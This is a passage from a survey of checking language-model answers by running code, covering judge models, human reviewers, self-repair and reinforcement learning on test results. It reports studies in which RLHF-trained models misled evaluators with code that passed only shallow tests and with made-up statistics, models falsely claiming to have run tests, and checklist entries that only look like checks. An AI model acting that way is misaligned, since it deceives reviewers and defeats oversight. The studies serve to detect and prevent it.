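A reviewing model may also respond to style. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that model judges may prefer fluent reasoning that contains logical errors, but it cites earlier work for this and doesn't measure how large the effect is in current models. Its own system translates each reasoning step into Prolog, a programming language for logic, then searches for a counterexample, meaning a case in which everything established earlier is true but the new step is false. A counterexample is equally strong evidence of an error however well the model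 wrote the step. Because the translation can introduce errors, the system makes two translations and compares them before it attributes an error to the reasoning.

The experiments in this section used general-purpose models that were asked to review answers. A later section covers models trained specifically to verify them.

### A study in which running code didn't help

*ReFlect* (Fan Huang, 2026) reports false-pass rates of 76 to 98% for nine ways of checking answers, one of which runs code. These figures don't measure quite what they seem to, so they may not show that running code is hardly better than asking for an opinion.

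Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B worked on 300 problems, 50 from each of six kinds: software repairs, questions about scientific papers, logic puzzles, competition maths, household task planning and questions about financial tables. A check then marked each answer as correct or not. Five of the nine checks gave these false-pass rates:

| Check | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The model criticises its answer in words | 76% | 90% |
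| A Python interpreter runs code | 79% | 91% |
| Fixed rules test the answer's format | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini reviews the answer independently | 84% | 90% |
| The check sees the correct answer, alongside the fixed rules | 87% | 87% |

The last row is hard to believe. A check that can see the correct answer should almost never approve a wrong one.

The scoring probably explains some of the false passes. Fan Huang counted any answer that scored below 1.0 as wrong. Answers about scientific papers earn partial credit for the words they share with a reference answer, so even a good answer may score below 1.0. The 50 software repairs scored zero under all nine checks because the models wrote prose instead of a patch in the required format, so any approval of them counted as a false pass.

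The models' low accuracy, which averaged about 17 to 22% under these methods, may explain much of the rest. The paper describes the false-pass rate in one place as the share of wrong answers that the check accepted, and in another as the share of all problems on which it accepted a wrong answer. By the second definition, a check that approved everything would score around 80%. The code-running check may have approved nearly everything, because the step for revising doubtful answers ran on only 9 of Llama's 300 problems and 54 of Qwen's. The figures suggest that the checks flagged too few answers, but they can't show that all checks are equally bad at catching wrong ones.

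The paper describes the check only as an external interpreter used as a verifier, so any explanation of why Python didn't reject more answers is partly a guess. Python can't check whether a sentence answers a question about a scientific paper. It can check a household plan only if someone has written the rules into a program, such as the rule that a door must be open before anyone takes something out. If the model also wrote that program, it may have repeated its misreading there.

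Python was more useful when it computed the answer. One competition problem concerns repeating decimals of the form 0.abcdabcd…, where each letter stands for a digit. The task is to count the different numerators that appear when all of these decimals are reduced to fractions in lowest terms, then give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. Qwen, reasoning in prose, counted only the numerators that share no factor with 9,999, which gave 6,000 and a final answer of 0. The method uses a standard formula from number theory, and a reader could easily accept it, but it leaves out numerators that do share a factor with 9,999.

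In another version of the experiment, Qwen wrote three Python programs for the same problem. Two of them went through all the fractions and printed 392, the correct answer. The third contained a mistake and printed 776, and a majority vote chose 392. Python listed the fractions almost instantly, so Qwen didn't need the formula.

Letting Python compute the maths and finance answers raised average accuracy across the 300 problems from 18.7% to 28.0%, but the gain depends heavily on the scoring. After Fan Huang rescored the finance questions and averaged three runs, the method scored 29.3%, compared with 26.9% for plain answers with no checking. The method with Python was also the most likely to repeat an error. On 30.6% of the problems it got wrong with Llama, it gave the same wrong answer in all three runs, compared with 21.4% for plain answers. A user who gets the same answer on a rerun may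 only be seeing the same faulty approach again.

### When a person reviews the answer

People may understand the purpose of a request better than a model does, but they have limited time to check its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people approve of.

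For programming, Wen and colleagues used a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They wanted a reward that would imitate human approval, so they first observed how evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts.

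Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs written before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could write tests and run the code, and earned more money for correct verdicts. The researchers determined which programs worked by running the full test suites, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

| | Before training | After training |
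|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that worked barely changed. The second row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so both figures refer to the same problems. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the change. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes on the later programs, although with so few people the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

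Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test an evaluator tried, but after training, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, the program produced after training passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite. The program from before training passed 58.3% of the suite, yet programs like it often failed the first test.

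The later programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so the evaluators relied more on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious faults that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

These evaluators did run the code, so the result shows the risk of limited testing as much as the risk of relying on reading. Their tests missed errors in the same way as testing `sorted(xs)[-2]` only on lists without repeats.

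Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in a reading task where there was nothing to run. Another small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to judge the answer. Training with a reward based on general user preferences raised the share of wrong answers they approved from 46.7% to 70.2%. Training with a reward based on judgments of this particular task raised it from 41.0% to 65.1%. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

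The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the percentages may not apply to current products or to professional code review. The programming reward was only an imitation of human approval. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the model got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the weak reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

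### How training on approval preserves missed errors

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, 60% contain errors that the reviewer catches, and 20% contain errors that the reviewer misses. The reviewer then approves 40% of the answers, half of which are wrong. Training on approval makes approved answers more likely, but it can't favour the right ones over the wrong ones, because both earn the same reward.

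If training removed all the caught errors and kept the right answers and missed errors in proportion, half of the answers would be right and half would contain missed errors. Accuracy would rise from 20% to 50%, but approval would rise from 40% to 100%, and the false-pass rate from 25% (20 of the 80 wrong answers) to 100%. The reviewer would be as skilled as before but would no longer catch anything, because the only errors left would be those this reviewer misses.

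In practice the two groups won't grow equally, because training favours whichever approved answers the model can learn to produce more easily. A small model may be unable to learn to solve difficult programming problems but still learn to write code that handles small, simple inputs. Most of the extra approval then comes from errors that reviewers miss, which fits the programming experiment. This can happen without the model intending to deceive.

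The same selection can happen without training. A user who keeps asking for new answers until one looks right will reject the answers with errors they notice and may accept one with an error they missed. The Game of 24 calculation above describes this situation, with GPT-4 as the user. A developer who compares two versions of a model by showing their answers to the same reviewers takes a similar risk, because the preferred version may only be better at avoiding errors those reviewers notice.

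Reviewers miss fewer errors when they have more time or expertise, or when their mistakes have little to do with the model's. Testing on inputs the model could not have fit also helps. None of these removes the effect completely, and the remaining gaps in any fixed check matter more the harder a developer trains against it.

### Claims to have run something

A model can also write that it has run code when it hasn't, for example "I ran the tests and they all passed." Transluce, an organisation that studies AI systems, described this behaviour in a 2025 report on OpenAI's o3. A reviewer who believes the claim may not run the tests, and may therefore miss an error they would have exposed.

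Models also describe checks that have no visible effect on their work. In a small trial, Fan Huang told Llama and Qwen to stop every few steps and complete a checklist covering consistency, unsupported assumptions and whether they were still on track. Of 100 checklist entries by Qwen, 90 were stock phrases such as "No contradictions with earlier steps," which read like records of a check but don't show that one happened. The checklist changed Qwen's answer in one of 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and never changed Llama's.

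An invented test result could persuade a reviewer, as the invented statistics did in the reading task. If reviewers approve answers that mention successful tests and never ask to see the tests, training on their approval will reward the model for saying that tests passed, whether or not it ran them. A fixed reward has the same weakness if it depends on the words "all tests passed" appearing in the model's message.

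The remedy is to have the executor, rather than the model, write the record. A useful log contains the command, the output, the time and the exit status, a number that a program returns to show whether it finished normally. A reviewer can then compare the model's claim with the log or, better, repeat the run. The log should also identify the version of the code, because a model may test a function, edit it and then report the earlier result.

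## Using execution results while producing an answer

A developer can use execution to improve a model's answers without retraining the model. The executor can compute the answer, test several candidates so the developer can discard those that fail, or return an error message that the model uses to try again.

### Letting a program compute the answer

In program-aided reasoning, the model reads a question and writes a program, and the program's output becomes the answer. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) showed Codex a few worked examples in which the reasoning steps were lines of Python. In one example, a woman with $23 buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the three numbers under descriptive names, multiplies the price by the number of bagels and subtracts the result from 23. Python calculates that $8 is left, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

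On the school maths problems in GSM8K, Codex scored 65.6% with a chain of thought and 72.0% when it wrote programs for Python to run. Gao and colleagues then made the questions harder by replacing one number in each with a random integer of up to seven digits. The chain-of-thought score fell to 23.1% and the program score to 61.2%. For 16 of the 25 questions they inspected, the written reasoning was nearly identical before and after the change, so the model had usually kept its method and got the arithmetic wrong. Python handles large numbers as easily as small ones, so the drop in the program score must have another cause, such as worse programs or questions that no longer made sense.

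Programs also raised Codex's score from 73.0% to 96.7% on questions about how many objects of a given kind are in a list. To count vegetables, the model lists each vegetable with its quantity, and Python adds up the quantities. If the model mistakenly lists a fridge, Python will include it in the total. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests combining program-aided reasoning with a separate check.

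### What newer models gain from tools

Newer models need less help with school arithmetic, but many still gain from tools on problems that require a lot of computation. *MathConstraint* (2026) tests models on combinatorial problems, in which a solution has to satisfy many conditions at once. Claude 4.6 Sonnet solved 18.5% without tools and 70.5% when it could run Python. About 60% of its Python calls used brute-force loops, which are easy to write and try combinations one by one, a process that is tedious in prose.

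Gains were smaller in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), which gave models access to SageMath, a computer algebra system. Every model solved more problems with the tool, with gains averaging 9.7 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 for Kimi to 27.8 for Qwen. Open-weight models gained more than closed models (15.3 points on average versus 6.5), partly because they had done worse without the tool.

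*The Endless Exam* (2026) scores the quality of mathematical objects that models construct. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.90 without tools and 143.16 with them. It produced valid constructions for all 69 problems either way, so the tools improved the quality of its constructions, not the number that were valid. But the tools included web access as well as code, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from running programs.

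*EngTrace* (2025) offered Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini a Python interpreter for engineering problems and found no gain beyond its margin. Claude used the interpreter on 66% of the problems and GPT-5.4 mini on only 18%, so requiring its use might have given a different result. The models' mistakes may also not have been calculation errors.

### Sampling many programs and discarding failures

In filtering, the model writes several programs for the same request, with some randomness so that they differ. The system runs each one on the available tests and discards any that fail. Suppose a model writes five versions of a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and the user has supplied one example, that [4, 9, 2] should give 4. A version that returns the smallest value gives 2 and is discarded. The other four pass, including `sorted(xs)[-2]`.

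The system can choose among those four without knowing any additional correct answers, by running them on a new input and comparing their outputs. If three versions return 3 for [5, 5, 3] and one returns 5, a majority vote selects one of the three. This fails if most of the versions overlook the word "distinct", because the wrong output then wins the vote. Filtering can't help if none of the versions is right. A later section covers how often a program that passes the filter is still wrong.

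*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combined filtering with voting to choose among programs written for MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Codex scored 61.4% with a single program and 72.2% when the system chose from ten.

### One round of repair

Repair uses a failed program as the starting point for the next attempt. In the running example, the executor calls the function on [5, 5, 3] and gets 5. The model then receives the original request, its own program and the failure, along with an instruction to correct the program:

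```
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]

Failed: assert second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 3
Actual result: 5
```

The message doesn't show what is wrong with the code. The model has to trace the 5 to the repeated number and recognize that the request was for distinct values. It can then change the second line to `return sorted(set(xs))[-2]`.

The executor runs the new version on all the tests, including [4, 9, 2], to check that the change hasn't broken anything. If the developer has written a test that expects the function to return nothing for [7], the new version fails it with an "index out of range" error and another round begins. Without that test, the process stops here and the function still crashes on [7].

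Chen, Lin and colleagues called their version of this process Self-Debug. The model received examples of debugging in its prompt and no extra training. It could take up to ten rounds, though most successful repairs needed no more than three. The researchers varied what the model received after a failure:

- a sentence saying that the program was wrong
- the failed test and the actual result
- the test result, with an instruction to explain the code line by line before changing it
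- the test result, with an instruction to trace the program's steps in words.

In one task, a model translated C++ programs into Python. One C++ function counted the zeros at the end of a factorial using integer division, which drops the remainder. The model translated the division as `/`, which keeps the fraction in Python, so the function returned 1.8 instead of 1 for an input of 9. After seeing the failed test, the model changed `/` to `//`, which rounds down.

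The table gives the percentage of programs that were correct. For the second column, the model wrote one new program whenever its first was wrong.

| Model and task | First program | One fresh attempt | Repair, told only "wrong" | Repair with test result | Repair with test result and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, translation | 80.4 | 84.5 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4, translation | 77.3 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 90.4 |
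| Codex, MBPP | 61.4 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 |

Most of GPT-4's gain on code translation came from running the code. When GPT-4 had to judge its translations without running them, its best score was 78.4%. Explaining the code added little once the model had the test result.

The translation scores are somewhat inflated because the model saw all ten tests used to grade its answer. On MBPP it saw one test, and two others were hidden. The comparison with fresh attempts also favours repair, since the model could make up to ten repairs but only one fresh attempt.

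### Repair compared with fresh attempts

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones, allowing each method the same total number of programs. They tested GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, which includes competition problems. Writing ten programs and repairing each failure once solved 5% more problems than writing 20 new programs. Writing two programs and repairing each failure ten times solved 3% fewer than writing only new ones. GPT-4's largest gain from repair was about 8%. GPT-3.5 gained only marginally on the same problems, and only when it started with many programs.

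Starting with more programs makes it more likely that one is nearly right. Ten repairs of a program that uses the wrong method may all keep that method. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) measured this tendency in small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, which had up to eight retries on each of 378 exercises. In one group of retries, the models saw only the original request. In the others, they also saw their failed program.

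| Model size (parameters) | Fresh attempts | Failed program, told only "wrong" | Failed program and test result | Test result and written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the two smaller models, seeing the failed program did more harm than good. They often copied it, and across the three sizes, 33 to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14% of fresh attempts. Giving the models the test result made no measurable difference compared with telling them only that the program was wrong. If Verma had compared repair with making no second attempt, the smallest model would have appeared to gain 12.2 points from feedback.

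The 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a similar experiment on small models, in which the reported benefit came from the failed test itself because it gives the model a concrete counterexample. The value of test results to small models is therefore still in dispute. The harm from seeing a failed program is clearer. In Verma's experiments, it shrank as the models' first attempts got better, because a strong model's failed program is more often worth editing.

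Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found that repair raised the scores of all seven models tested, including Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With up to four repairs, the models gained 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP, mostly in the first two rounds. But the same tests triggered each repair and determined the score, so a model could never lose a right answer. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's first attempts may also have failed because its reasoning text interfered with extracting the code, which a retry can fix without any debugging. Arimbur also reports that repair compares better with fresh attempts as models become more capable, which fits Verma's results.

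### Why the diagnosis limits repair

Some error messages make the correction almost obvious. If Python reports that a name is undefined, the model can usually find the misspelling or the missing definition. A wrong output is harder to trace to its cause. In Arimbur's experiment, models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of programs that ran and gave the wrong result.

Olausson and colleagues tested how much diagnosis matters by asking 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 programs that GPT-4 had written. Two people diagnosed each program. GPT-4 also diagnosed each program twice, then attempted 25 repairs from each human diagnosis and each of its own. It succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own diagnoses and 52.6% with the human ones. On competition problems, the rates were 3.67% and 14.67%.

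GPT-4's diagnoses were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for people. This seems to account for most of the difference in repair success, which was 33.3% with GPT-4's diagnoses and 52.6% with human ones. If repairs succeeded only after accurate diagnoses, GPT-4 turned about 56% of its own accurate diagnoses into working programs (33.3 divided by 0.60) and about 58% of the human ones (52.6 divided by 0.91). This calculation is rough, because a few repairs may have succeeded despite a bad diagnosis and the researchers judged accuracy only at a glance. People also suggested large changes to the method slightly more often, and sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

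A better diagnosis can also come from another model. When Olausson and colleagues had a stronger model diagnose a weaker model's programs, the weaker model repaired more of them and did better than it did with fresh attempts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes FLARE, a system in which a small additional model estimates which lines are most likely to contain the fault.

### When the model writes its own tests

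Most requests for code don't come with tests, so developers often ask the model to write them. These tests can repeat the code's mistake, and they can also reject correct code. If the model writes a correct function but its test wrongly expects 5 for [5, 5, 3], the executor reports a failure, and the model may break the function by removing `set` to pass the test.

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write a program and ten tests for each problem. On HumanEval, 89.8% of the expected outputs in GPT-4o's tests were right, but all of them were right for only 59.1% of the problems, and one wrong test is enough to reject a correct program.

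On the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition tasks, 65.4% of GPT-4o's programs failed at least one test that the model had written, but about 87% of those programs were correct. On medium problems, more of GPT-4o's programs were wrong, and only about 30% of those that failed a test were correct. A wrong program passed every test on about 2% of the problems at each level. In this study, bad tests mostly caused correct programs to fail. The models wrote their tests from the problem description, and wrong programs may pass more often when a model sees the faulty code first, as in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment.

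This explains why repair helped GPT-4o on medium problems but did little on easy ones. When the model learned only that its program had failed, its score rose from 33.1% to 41.1% on medium problems and from 89.3% to 89.9% on easy ones. When it was given the details of the failed test, it scored only 36.0% on medium problems and 85.5% on easy ones, probably because the details included wrong expected values. After one round of detailed feedback, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 89.0% to 81.1% on a version of HumanEval with an expanded set of scoring tests.

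One of the paper's examples shows how a wrong test can misdirect a repair. The task is to shift the digits of a number to the right, or reverse them if the shift is greater than the number of digits. For 12345 and a shift of 6, the program correctly returns 54321, but the model's test lists 51234 as the expected output. The program also wrongly reverses the digits when the shift is exactly 5. The failed test doesn't reveal this fault and may lead the model to change the part that works.

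Chen, Tao and colleagues instead showed the model what happened inside the program. The executor ran the program on the model's test inputs and recorded the variables before and after each block of code. The model received these values, but not the expected output or the test result, and had to decide whether the program followed the specification. In Self-Debug, by contrast, the model wrote the traces itself.

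The gains were small but more consistent. After one round, GPT-4o rose from 87.8% to 89.0% on the expanded HumanEval, a gain of two problems out of 164, and from 46.0% to 47.3% on LiveCodeBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 55.8% to 57.1% on LiveCodeBench, but Llama 3 70B fell from 73.8% to 70.1% on HumanEval. Using recorded values avoids the problem of wrong expected outputs, but the model still has to identify the fault.

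### Checking equations as the model writes them

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) checks equations while the model is still writing its reasoning. A program scans the text for completed equations and passes them to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which substitutes numbers for the symbols and compares the two sides. For example, if the model writes (a + b)² = a² + b², substituting a = 1 and b = 2 gives 9 on the left and 5 on the right.

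The model keeps writing during the check, which takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time. If the two sides differ, the system stops the model, deletes everything it wrote after the faulty step, and adds a short note that marks the line as wrong and gives the two values. The model continues from there and has to find the correction itself. The system interrupts at most three times per question.

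Elimelech and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 2,700 algebra and calculus problems, five times each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote only 6 to 7% more text, far less than a second full attempt would need. Nearly all the improvement came from answers in which the checker had found a fault.

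The checker covers only part of the reasoning. Depending on the model, it found a faulty equation in 22 to 72% of the answers that were wrong without checking, and 21 to 51% of those ended up right after the interruption. It skips definitions and equations whose two sides contain different symbols, and it can't detect mistakes expressed in words. It also checks each equation separately, so every check passes if the model misreads the question but does the algebra correctly.

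Some interruptions were probably unnecessary. The system interrupted 53.1% of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 37.6% of its answers were wrong without checking. When an interruption was unnecessary, the model may have been about to correct itself, or the checker may have rejected an equation that was true under the problem's assumptions. The experiment also didn't test random interruptions, so it can't separate the benefit of locating the fault from the benefit of telling the model to redo a step. None of the three models was specially trained to respond to these interruptions. A later section covers training models to use feedback over several turns.

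## Training models on execution results

Repairing code doesn't change a model's parameters, so a model that corrects `sorted(xs)[-2]` after a failed test may write the same faulty function in its next conversation. Developers can use test results as a reward in training to make the correction last.

### Turning test results into training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats four steps:

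1. The model writes several different answers to the same problem.
2. An executor runs each answer in its own sandbox.
3. A fixed rule converts the result into a reward, such as 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with higher rewards become more probable and the others less probable.

The adjusted model then writes the next set of answers. This method needs problems with tests, but nobody has to write solutions for the model to imitate. The company DeepSeek describes a large run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step used 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

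### The group-relative advantage in GRPO

A pass on a hard problem helps show which answers to encourage, but a pass on an easy problem helps little because nearly every answer passes. Training procedures therefore use an answer's advantage, which is its reward compared with the expected reward on that problem.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, trains a second model to predict the expected reward. This value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the prediction with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. For answer i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

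Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model writes eight programs and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The same calculation for other results gives:

| Programs that pass, out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
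|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.

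This means a problem is useful for GRPO only if the model already solves it occasionally. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85% chance of containing no passing answer. With 64 answers per question, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, the chance is still 53%.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to unusual results. Without the division, the only pass in a group of eight would have an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that this introduces a bias, and some versions of GRPO leave the division out.

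The advantages then enter the objective, the quantity that training tries to increase. Let ρᵢ be the probability of answer i under the new parameters divided by its probability under the parameters that produced it. For each question, the objective is the average over the group of

min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × D.

The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a passing program has an advantage of +1.73. Before any adjustment, ρᵢ is 1 and the first term is 1.73. Making the program 20% more probable raises the term to 2.08, but any further increase in probability adds nothing. For a failing program, the term stops improving once the program is 20% less probable. Clipping stops one batch of answers from changing the model too much.

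D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets how much that distance counts. DeepSeek used a small β of 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. In the first reinforcement stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which lets a program's probability grow elevenfold. It chose a high limit because a low one could stop the model from learning from many tokens.

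### From CodeRL to PPOCoder

When Le and colleagues published CodeRL in 2022, models solved so few competition problems that a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 for any other would nearly always have been 0. CodeRL used a graded scale: −1.0 for a program that didn't compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed a test, and +1.0 for one that passed every test. With this scale, a model that hasn't yet written a correct program can still learn to write ones that run. For example, a version of the list function with a missing bracket gets −1.0, a version that misspells `sorted` gets −0.6, and `sorted(xs)[-2]` gets −0.3 if its tests include [5, 5, 3].

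Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept this scale in a system called PPOCoder. They used PPO, added a penalty for moving away from the original model, and gave extra reward to programs structured like a correct one. After fine-tuning on APPS without reinforcement learning, the model underlying both CodeRL and PPOCoder solved 1.30% of the test problems in one attempt. CodeRL raised this to 1.71% and PPOCoder to 1.74%, so PPOCoder solved one or two more problems than CodeRL out of 5,000.

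PPOCoder solved 68.2% of the problems in MBPP, which neither system had trained on, with 80 attempts per problem, compared with 63.0% for CodeRL. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that CodeRL had memorised more of APPS, because its training also rewarded it for reproducing the reference solutions token by token.

No tests were available when PPOCoder was trained to complete unfinished functions, so the execution reward depended on whether the code compiled. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, but the share that exactly matched the original code rose only from 42.61% to 42.63%. Wang and colleagues had found the same pattern with their compilation reward.

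### Learning to use feedback over several turns

CodeRL and PPOCoder reduced each test result to a number during training. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also showed the model the error message and trained it to respond to it. The model wrote a program, which ran on a few public tests. If any failed, the model saw the failures and tried again, writing up to three programs in total. The final program then ran on a larger set of private tests. The reward was +1 if it passed every public and private test and −1 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.2 for any response without valid code. PPO used these rewards to update the model.

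The private tests matter because the feedback includes the expected outputs of the public ones. If the reward depended only on the public tests, the model could learn to copy those outputs into its next program.

In one problem, the program must find the largest remainder from dividing a by b, where both lie between two given numbers, l and r, and b is no larger than a. The trained model's first program returned half of r, rounded down, which is often right for odd r but gives 13 instead of 12 for l = 8 and r = 26. Given that failure, the model wrote a program that tried every value of b, which was too slow for numbers near a billion. After a timeout message, the model wrote a third program that returned the remainder from dividing r by the first whole number above half of r, or by l if l was larger. This program passed all the tests.

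Gehring and colleagues trained two Llama 3.1 models on about 12,700 competition problems and tested them on 165 others. The table gives the percentage solved with up to three programs per problem.

| Model (parameters) | Before training, separate attempts | Before training, with feedback | After training, separate attempts | After training, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 11.8 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
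| 70 billion | 26.2 | 27.4 | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, feedback made little difference, and the models often returned the same program again. Afterwards they made larger changes and fixed more errors. The 70-billion model also improved from 75.0% to 80.4% on a version of HumanEval with extra tests, although it had trained only on competition problems. (The paper's text twice gives 38.0% instead of 40.1% for the main result, which would still be a large gain.)

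Several comparisons suggest that the models really learned to use the feedback:

- When the trained models received feedback from an unrelated problem, they repaired far fewer programs. The chance of solving a problem in at least one of ten sessions fell only slightly, so part of the gain came from trying more varied programs.
- An 8-billion model that saw no feedback during training reached only 10.9%.
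- Imitation didn't help. Fine-tuning on successful sessions, of which the 70-billion model had produced 313,639, left the two models at 10.0% and 27.2%.

The method also needed far fewer programs than earlier systems. The trained 70-billion-parameter Llama solved 40.1% of the problems with at most three programs each, while AlphaCodium, which used GPT-4, solved 29% of the same problems by choosing five programs from 100. The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama solved 16.0% with three programs, while AlphaCode's 9-billion-parameter model solved 13.3% with 1,000. But before this training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama already solved about 27% with three programs, so most of the reduction in programs relative to AlphaCodium came from starting with a newer model.

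### DeepSeek-R1 and coding agents

DeepSeek applied verifiable rewards on a much larger scale. It trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. For competition programming, the reward came from running the model's code on test cases. For mathematics, a rule compared the model's final answer with the stored correct answer. The model received a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places.

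During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it rechecked earlier steps more often. The mathematics reward only compared its answers with the correct ones, so the gain is evidence for verifiable rewards in general, not for execution. R1, which was also trained on examples and human preferences, scored 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 50.0% for R1-Zero. R1 could not use tools, so any benefit from running code had to come through training.

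For these tasks, DeepSeek avoided trained reward models because the language model could learn to exploit them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports little improvement over DeepSeek's earlier model on software engineering. Evaluating a change to a real project took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

Later coding agents, such as codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex, learned from long sessions in which a model reads files, edits them and runs commands. GRPO can treat a session like a single program, giving it one reward at the end and comparing that reward with those of other sessions on the same task. But a session may contain hundreds of actions, and a single final reward doesn't show which actions affected the outcome.

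### Finding the step that caused a failure

The same difficulty exists within a short program. Suppose the model writes this version of the list function:

```
def second_largest(xs):
    ordered = sorted(xs)
    return ordered[-2]
```

The program fails on [5, 5, 3] because its second line doesn't remove repeats. Standard GRPO gives every token in the answer the same negative advantage, so it also discourages the correct first and third lines. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

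Comparing answers within a group solves part of this problem. If all eight programs begin with the same line and two pass, the two passing programs raise that line's probability and the six failing ones lower it by the same total amount (2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58). Lines that appear mainly in failing programs still become less probable. The comparison works less well for long programs, because two answers may share little text after the first few lines.

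Le and colleagues trained a second model, called a critic, to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass. They used the critic's internal values to score individual tokens. These scores give more detailed feedback than one final reward, but they are predictions and can be wrong.

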